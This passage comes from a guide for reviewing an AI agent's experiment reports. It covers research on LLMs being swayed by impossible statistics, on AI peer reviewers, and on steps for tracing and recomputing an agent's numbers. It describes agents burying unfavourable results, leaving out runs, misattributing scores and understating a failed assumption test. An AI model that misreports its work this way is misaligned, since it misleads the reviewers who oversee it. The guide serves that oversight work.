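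Suppose the agent in the running example opens with the gain of 3.5 points and mentions near the end that the new model gets fewer medical questions right than the old one. For a company that plans to use the model in hospitals, the medical result is the important one. A reviewer who reads to the end can catch this problem from the report alone, as long as the agent included the result.

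## Using a second AI to check the numbers

A reviewer without time to check an agent's report could ask a second AI to do it. The second AI can redo arithmetic in seconds, but it learned from human writing and human ratings, so apparent rigor might sway it too.

### Four sources that disagree

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested this with workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting figures and a language model had to produce one estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a software company keeps. A senior partner says 45%, a bank says 48% and a corporate customer says 45%, all without describing a method. An analyst says 75%.

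The researchers varied how the analyst supported the claim. In some versions, the analyst gave only the figure. In others, the analyst also described a study of 2,400 customer accounts, either with no statistics, with a plausible 95% confidence interval of 72–78%, or with an interval of 74.97–75.03%.

The last interval is impossible. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.88 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is almost 60 times narrower than that and would require a sample of about 8 million accounts.

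To measure how far the model followed the analyst, Pradhan and Goley adapted the weight of advice, using the average of the other sources in place of a person's first estimate:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The other three sources average 46%. If the model estimates 65%, the index is (65 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.66, so the estimate is about two thirds of the way from that average to the analyst's figure of 75%.

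Describing a suitable method increased the analyst's influence on the models, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. They should have added none, since an impossible interval is no better than a missing one and gives some reason to doubt the analyst. However, technical language about a method that did not suit the question added little influence, which suggests the models were responding to some of the content.

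### What the 74% average hides

The average covers three scenarios whose results differed. For the customer scenario, the table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%.

| Model | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
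| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost no extra credit for the impossible interval, which is how a sensible reader would respond. The other three models gave extra credit for it.

In the other two scenarios, the analyst influenced all six models at least as much with impossible statistics as with valid ones. In one, about advertising, the analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the smallest p-value the test could produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the other, about disease prevalence, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too unreliable to correlate above about 0.75. Both numbers look like unusually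 strong evidence to a reader who misses these limits.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

Pradhan and Goley also gave each model only the analyst's message and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer. The models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of cases. Five of the six usually identified the impossible correlation, but none found the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. The advertising result therefore mostly reflects an inability to detect the error, while the disease result shows models failing to use an ability they had.

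When the models had to weigh four sources, they seldom questioned the interval. In the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read, between 12% and 29% of responses did so, and roughly half to three quarters of those endorsed the analyst anyway. For example, one analyst claimed 49% with an interval of 48.97–49.03%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet wrote that "something seems off", then settled on 52–55%, an index of between 0.8 and 0.9.

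Giving the analyst some weight was reasonable, because only the analyst had described a method and the interval could have been a typing error. The comparison also changed both the number of sources, from four to one, and the instructions, from producing an estimate to looking for faults. Either change could explain why the models noticed more. When told to look for faults, they also criticized every valid claim, so an AI reviewer's objection means little unless it names a specific error.

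### Telling the model to check

The researchers then added instructions to the four-source task. Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in some models, but usually reduced the influence of valid ones too. The most detailed instruction was a checklist of the kinds of error the researchers had planted, including intervals too narrow for the sample size. The table gives the index with and without the checklist.

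| Model | Impossible statistics: without → with checklist | Valid statistics: without → with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

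Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions produce general skepticism rather than discernment. That seems too pessimistic about the checklist. It somewhat reduced the influence of valid evidence in Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, but it reduced the influence of impossible evidence more, and the gap between the two widened in all six models. The larger problem is that a real reviewer doesn't know in advance which errors to list.

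### Newer models and planted errors

The six models are all older than the best ones available in late 2026, and newer studies have not repeated the four-source test. The closest study is *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The models flagged 97.9% of fabricated news articles shown alone, but they also flagged 45.7% of genuine passages, and they still based forecasts on the fabrications.

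Other studies plant errors in real papers and ask AI systems to review them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The numerical errors included swapped digits and percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows how many of these Claude Opus 4.7 found in four setups.

| Setup | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
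|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request for a review | 56% | 56% |
| Detailed instructions | 79% | 84% |
| One-sentence request, able to run code | 42% | 42% |
| Detailed instructions, able to run code | 91% | 87% |

The ability to run code helped only when the instructions told the model what to check. On the astrophysics papers, the agent given a short request ran no calculations, while the agent given detailed instructions wrote 21 multi-line scripts. The detailed instructions also lowered the agent's rate of false alarms on papers without planted errors. This result is better than Pradhan and Goley's, perhaps because the agent was asked to find errors and could calculate the right answer instead of judging whether a number looked odd.

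Most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of the objections to mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, compared with 67% in machine-learning papers.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. The marketing professionals who reviewed AI-written analyses were also weak at catching omissions. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were false alarms.

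A planted numerical error usually contradicts something else in the paper, but a misattributed number often doesn't, so a second AI has to trace that number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed that finding the same value somewhere in the agent's files is not enough.

### What people and AI reviewers each catch

AI reviewers can also find problems that nobody planted. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and some from AI agents that could read the papers' data and code.

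GPT-5.2 met all three standards with 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. Its criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones were more often important. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked, including minor ones that lowered their percentage. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards.

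The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for statistical rigor and for reading the code, which one scientist said would take too much time to do regularly. They most often criticized the AI reviewers for not knowing what is normal in a field. Another common failure was saying that something was missing when the paper contained it. One AI reviewer said an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias, although the paper gave an equation for doing so.

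*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 statistical projects from a graduate course, each with its code. These projects are closer to an agent's report. About five students had reviewed each one, and the instructor had checked their comments. Four versions of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same projects. Each version found only about a third of the problems that people had raised, and most of the agents' points were ones that people had not raised.

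| Found only by AI reviewers | Found only by people |
|---|---|
| Code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong quantity | Conclusions that did not follow from the results |
| Results typed into the report that did not match the code's output | Misread results, such as a flat curve blamed on a failed calculation |
| Data loaded in reverse order | Too many significant figures, or a reversed time axis in a chart |

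In one project, students compared a disease model with and without immigration. An AI agent noticed that the code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so both versions almost certainly ran without it. The researchers read the code and agreed, which meant the comparison was meaningless. The student reviewers had little chance of noticing the error from the report alone.

A student reviewer looked into a sudden spike in COVID cases and found a news article explaining that one facility had reported a backlog of about 12,000. The agents could not have done this because they had no internet access. Lee and colleagues verified selected examples but not every AI finding, and some of the agents' advice was wrong. One agent found a real bug but proposed a fix that would have introduced another. People also caught excessive digits that the agents overlooked, which suggests that checking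 for false precision is a poor task to delegate to agents.

### Style and agreement

AI reviewers may also respond to how a paper is written. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had a language model rewrite machine-learning papers without doing any new research, and AI reviewers raised the papers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The rewriting model had access to the AI's first review, so it could address specific complaints. An agent that revises its report in response to an AI reviewer can do the same.

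Agreement between two AI reviewers is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. In Baumann and colleagues' data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from different people. Litvak's pooled results show that a second AI can still add something, but its approval should not count as a fully independent opinion.

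### One claim at a time

These results suggest giving an AI reviewer one claim at a time, with its evidence and a specific calculation to perform. In the running example, the human reviewer could supply the sentence reporting 74.8%, the file of 400 answers and the log of that run, then ask the AI to recount the score and calculate the confidence interval. This is an inference from Pradhan and Goley's finding that models caught the impossible interval when they saw it alone. Pradhan and Goley did not test separate checks as a remedy, and none of these studies compared checking claims separately with checking them together in agents' reports.

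Evidence on multi-step reviewing systems is mixed. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, has to download and read cited papers. On astrophysics papers it caught 47% of planted citation errors, while a general agent that could have downloaded the cited papers, but never did, caught 27%. Yet GPT-5.5, in a single pass with short instructions, came within two percentage points of Skepthical's overall detection rate in both fields tested. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that a system that keeps a running summary of the paper did better than a single prompt on flawed claims and reasoning, but barely better on small mathematical errors.

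Checking each claim separately would also miss errors that appear only when someone compares claims, such as an abstract that contradicts a table. An AI that sees only the 74.8% and its log cannot tell that the agent measured the old model on a different set of questions, so someone still has to read the whole report.

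## How to review an agent's metrics and experiment summary

Researchers have tested several techniques that a reviewer could use on an agent's report, but apparently not a complete review procedure. In the six steps below, the reviewer makes their own judgments and calculations first and reads the agent's explanation last, because an explanation can persuade a reviewer who has not yet checked anything.

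| Step | What to request from the agent | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what result would change the decision | Nothing yet | Tested only together with other measures |
| 2. Ask what a trivial baseline scores | How often each answer is the correct one | Follows from arithmetic |
| 3. Trace headline numbers, and a random sample of the others, to their runs | The file, run and code behind each number | Researchers have tested programs that do this, but not the effect on reviewers' decisions |
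| 4. Ask how many runs the agent made and which it left out | A list of every run it started | Follows from evidence that agents select runs |
| 5. Recompute the main results | Each model's answer to each item | Tested together with other measures |
| 6. Read the explanation | The agent's account of its method | Follows from experiments on checking AI answers |

### Write down what would change the decision

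In the running example, the reviewer might write: "Switch to the new model if it gains at least 2 points on the same items and none of them appear in its training data." Setting the threshold first stops the reviewer from seeing a gain of 3.5 points and then deciding that 3.5 is enough. The condition about training data makes leakage a reason to reject the result, so the reviewer doesn't have to weigh an unquantified caveat against a measured gain.

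The closest test of this step is *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), in which AI agents carried out complete social-science studies on four datasets. In one version, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own code to prepare the data and calculate the results. In the other, standard code did those two jobs, and a researcher had to approve the question and method before seeing any results, and then approve the final paper. Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced each study, found critical failures in 72 of the 100 uninterrupted runs and 16 of the 100 runs with standard code and human approval.

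The restricted version's failure rate is low partly because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed paper. The experts judged that the method could not support a causal claim in 35 of the restricted runs, so at least 19 of those runs did not count as failures, presumably because the researcher had stopped them. Counting this way makes sense for a review procedure, whose purpose is to stop bad papers, but it means the agents' own work may have improved much less than the failure rate did.

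A follow-up experiment varied the code and the approvals separately, with 20 runs for each combination. The table shows how many runs failed.

| | Researcher's approval required | No approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the agent | 45% | 70% |

Overall, 11 of 40 runs failed with standard code and 23 of 40 with the agent's code, a difference unlikely to be chance. With approvals, 13 of 40 failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them, a difference that could more easily be chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for standard code than for approvals. The final approval also came after the results were known, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of deciding early.

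### Ask what a trivial baseline scores

The bar exam model's 93.7% accuracy sounded good only to people who didn't know that predicting a pass for everyone would have scored higher. The reviewer can avoid the same mistake with the 400 items by asking how often each answer is the correct one. If the most common answer is correct for 100 items, a program that always gives it scores 25%, and both models are far better. If it is correct for 290, the program scores 72.5%, which beats the old model and is only nine items fewer than the new one got right.

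The reviewer should also ask whether the agent tested the old model under the same conditions, including the instructions and scoring rules. An agent can answer both questions in a few lines.

### Trace numbers to their runs

For each headline number, the reviewer needs the result file, the run that produced it, and the versions of the code and data. The reviewer then reads the labels in the file to confirm that 74.8% is the new model's score on these 400 items, and checks the old model's 71.3% the same way, since an error in either number changes the gain. Searching the files for "74.8" is not enough, because the search would find the number even if it were misattributed.

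Few people seem to check this thoroughly. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) found that, of 18 data visualization practitioners, eight looked for visible errors in AI output and five made spot checks, while four ran the AI's code and three compared its output with the raw data.

A long report has too many numbers to trace them all, but a reviewer can trace a random sample. If a share f of the claims is wrong and the reviewer checks k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong claim is:

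chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Each randomly chosen claim is correct with probability 1 − f, so (1 − f)^k is the probability that all k are correct.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance that 5 checks include an error | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 114 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 25% | 76% | 9 |

The formula slightly underestimates the chance of finding an error in a short report. If four of a report's 40 claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 22 of the claims has a 97% chance of checking at least one wrong one. The formula overestimates the chance of finding an error if the reviewer doesn't recognize every error they check. If 10% of claims are wrong and the reviewer recognizes only 60% of errors, the chance of finding one in 22 checks is about 74%.

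The reviewer should use a random number generator to pick which claims to check, because the numbers that attract attention may be the ones the agent got right. A single error is a reason to return the whole report, since correcting that number doesn't fix any errors in the unchecked ones.

### Ask about the other runs

The reviewer should request a list of every run the agent started, including those that failed or that it stopped early, with each run's settings, random seed and score. The agent might leave some runs out, so it helps to compare the list with the computing system's job records. The reviewer should also ask whether the agent chose the reported run before or after seeing its test score.

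If the agent reported the best of several attempts, the reported p-value is too low. A simple, cautious correction is to multiply it by the number of attempts. With five attempts, 0.03 becomes 0.15. A better check is to test the chosen model once on new questions, because luck on the original 400 questions will not carry over.

### Recompute the p-value

The two percentages correspond to 285 and 299 correct answers, so the new model got 14 more items right.

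A reviewer who has only these totals can test the difference as if each model had answered its own random sample of 400 questions. Together, the models got 584 of 800 answers right, or 73%. The calculation is:

standard error = √(0.73 × 0.27 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0314

z = 0.035 / 0.0314 ≈ 1.11

Here z is the gain in standard errors. A z of 1.11 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.26, so a gap this large would often occur by chance.

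The agent reported "p = 0.03", which could still be correct, because both models answered the same questions. A paired test uses this fact. It ignores the items that both models got right or both got wrong, and compares the number that the new model gained with the number it lost. The usual version, McNemar's test, is:

z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

The totals show that gained minus lost is 14, but not how large either number is.

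| Items gained | Items lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 21 | 7 | 0.008 |
| 28 | 14 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 36 | 0.13 |
| 115 | 101 | 0.34 |

With 28 gained and 14 lost, z is 14/√42, or 2.16, and p is 0.03. The only other patterns with the same net gain that round to 0.03 are 27 gained with 13 lost and 29 gained with 15 lost. The choice of paired test also matters slightly, since an exact version gives 0.04 for the same counts. The agent should therefore name its test and report both counts.

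To check those counts, the reviewer needs a file with one row per item, showing the correct answer, each model's answer and how the agent marked each answer. A spreadsheet can then count the gains and losses. A reviewer who accepts "p = 0.03" without the file is trusting the agent's counts. Relying on the test for separate samples could lead the reviewer to reject a real improvement.

The same counts give a 95% confidence interval for the gain:

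3.5 points ± 1.96 × √(42 − 14²/400) / 400 × 100

This gives an interval of 0.3 to 6.7 points. The improvement is statistically significant, but the interval includes gains well below the 2 points the reviewer wanted. The reviewer could ask for a larger test before switching models. The interval also doesn't account for leakage or any runs the agent discarded.

Trusted calculations can expose problems that AI reviewers play down. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, an agent studied whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. Its method assumed that people covered by the scheme and the comparison group had followed similar trends beforehand, but a standard test showed that they had not. Early drafts understated the problem, although AI reviewers had seen the result. It became a reason to block publication only after repeated reviews, and the human researcher then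 refused to approve the paper.

### Automatic checks with GRIM and statcheck

The GRIM test, which detects averages that are impossible for the sample size, also works for accuracy. Scores on 400 items are 0.25 points apart, so the new model could score 74.5% or 74.75%, but not 74.6%. However, about 40% of percentages with one decimal place are possible on 400 items, so many wrong figures would pass. With 1,000 items, every such percentage is possible, so the test is useless. For averages with two decimal places, *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) puts the limit at about 100 people per group.

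Crone and Green also describe GRIMMER, which checks standard deviations, and SPRITE, which builds sets of individual answers that fit the reported statistics. When applied to a Cornell Food and Brand Lab study of young children, SPRITE suggested that some of the children must have eaten at least 46 carrots. An impossible number can come from a typing error, so Crone and Green warn against treating one as proof of fabrication.

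Statcheck recalculates p-values from significance tests, but only those reported in the standard format used in psychology (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020, *statcheck*). It allows for rounding, so a reported t-statistic of 2.5 can stand for anything from 2.45 to 2.54. In a comparison with manual checking, statcheck classified 96.2% to 99.9% of results correctly, depending on its settings.

The program separately flags errors that move a result across the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found that one in eight papers that used significance tests had at least one such error.

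Statcheck can't check the agent's "p = 0.03" because the report gives no test statistic. If the agent had written "χ²(1) = 4.67, p = .03", statcheck could confirm that the two numbers match. (The χ² is the square of the paired test's z.) Statcheck also misses many results in tables, where agents put much of their evidence. It can also flag legitimate corrections. If an agent multiplied its p-value by five to account for five attempts and printed 0.15 beside the same χ², statcheck would report an inconsistency.

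GRIM and statcheck can't catch a misattributed number, because they only check whether the reported numbers are mathematically possible. Suppose the old model got 299 of 400 right on a different set of questions, and the agent reported this as the new model's score. GRIM would accept 74.8% because it is a possible score on 400 items. Statcheck would accept a p-value calculated from the wrong file as long as it matched the test statistic from that file. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) adds that these tools weren't designed for papers written entirely by AI, including the tables. Both checks are still worth running because they take only seconds.

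### Read the explanation last

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested whether relevant passages or AI-written explanations help people check AI answers against a source document. Both made people faster than having the document alone, but the explanations also made them rely more on the AI's answers and miss more of the wrong ones. This is a reason to open the result files before reading the agent's account of them, although the study did not vary reading order.

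The reviewer still needs the explanation at the end to judge whether the method suits the question. By then the reviewer can compare it with the recalculated results and ask the reason for any discrepancy.

A reviewer can also make an independent view of the data, such as a new chart drawn directly from the result file. Lee and colleagues watched novices make charts with ChatGPT and noted that the novices were using its charts to check its interpretations. They recommend that systems provide independent views, but they did not test the idea. A second chart can expose a hidden choice between totals and averages, but it will not reveal the mistake if both charts use the wrong file.

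*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence for working independently. On 122 questions where an AI had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People who instead solved parts of each problem without seeing the AI's answers did not show this difference.

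### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an AI's output. In one version, people give their own answer first. A reviewer could similarly write down the gain they expect, such as 1 point, before opening the report.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

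Newer experiments show that people who answer before seeing an AI's answer can still adopt its mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 cases each, giving their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show how much doing so helped.

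Srinivasan and Thomason also tried giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these reasons when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and generally helped more than showing them every time. In a test with science questions, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance. A reviewer who feels ready to approve a report could pause and ask the agent for the strongest reason to doubt its result.

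Forcing questions have had less success with longer AI output. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both, while a fourth answered none. The group asked about assumptions overrelied on the AI less than the group asked about changes, but no group differed significantly from the one with no questions. People rated the questions about changes as more helpful.

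Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but in their statistical model it is associated with lower accuracy than no questions. The model also estimates higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, although accuracy on those tasks was lower in the raw data. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the model would support the abstract, but readers can't confirm this without the data.

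Requiring a written response may be unnecessary. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbot advice on 150 people. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut the share of this advice that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, they followed 63.0% of it, which was not significantly different from either figure. The paper also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

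A reviewer can still write down an expected result in under a minute, and if the reported result is very different, that is a good reason to look at the files. But the evidence doesn't justify relying on this to catch errors. Reformatting the report is no substitute for checking the files either. Virk and Liu found that business professionals still struggled when the analysis was laid out in steps with alternatives.

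### Numbers linked to their source

An agent's software could make tracing much faster by linking each number to its source. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to do this for AI systems that answer questions from databases. The database gives each value an identifier, along with details such as the country, year and unit. The AI has to include that identifier whenever it writes the number. A separate program compares the written number with the stored one and marks it "verified" if they match. Because this program controls the mark, the AI can't create one by writing the word "verified".

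The operator chooses how close the match must be. In Solatorio's example, the stored figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%, and the AI writes 5.69%. The program displays a warning if the rule requires an exact match, but would verify the number if the rule allowed rounding to two decimal places.

Each run of an agent's experiments could save its results with identifiers in the same way. A reviewer could then hover over 74.8% and see which model, test set and run it came from. That would make a misattributed number easier to notice, but the program would not catch it automatically. It checks only that the number matches the stored value, not that the words around it are right, so the agent could cite the old model's score, describe it as the new model's, and still get a verified mark. The proposal also doesn't yet cover calculated values, such as the 3.5-point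 gain.

Solatorio did not test the verified marks on users and warns that people may take them as proof that the whole answer is correct. Random citations raised people's trust in AI answers, so a reviewer might well check less after seeing a page of verified marks.

### Digits and ranges that fit the evidence

The reviewer can ask the agent to write "299 of 400 correct (75%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 79%)" and "a gain of 3.5 points (0.3 to 6.7)". In the surveys by van der Bles and colleagues, adding a range to a number reduced trust only slightly. But no one has tested whether reviewers who see fewer digits or wider ranges catch more of an agent's errors.

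Software could enforce sensible rounding, but Solatorio's rule would need a change first, because it rounds both the written number and the stored one before comparing them. If the operator allowed rounding to whole percentages, the program would verify "75.4%" against a stored 74.75%, since both round to 75. To prevent this, the program should also reject any number with more decimal places than the rule allows.

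### Time and rejected work

If tracing a number takes two minutes, five checks take ten minutes and 22 take 44. In Lijo's example, where 10% of reports contained an error and a missed error wasted ten hours, the best total checking time was about 12 minutes. Checking 22 numbers by hand would make sense only when a missed error would waste considerably more time. If links to the source cut each check to 20 seconds, all 22 would take about seven minutes.

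Reviewers can also be too suspicious. When the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment had little trust in the AI, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% otherwise. Showing them the AI's reasons at those moments made them reject fewer. A reviewer who has just found an error in one report may likewise dismiss the next one unfairly. Zhu and colleagues did not report how often their researcher stopped a sound study. A reviewer who can't trace a number should ask for the missing file before rejecting it.

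A reviewer with only ten minutes could trace the two accuracy figures and three other numbers chosen at random while the agent prepares its list of runs and the file of answers.
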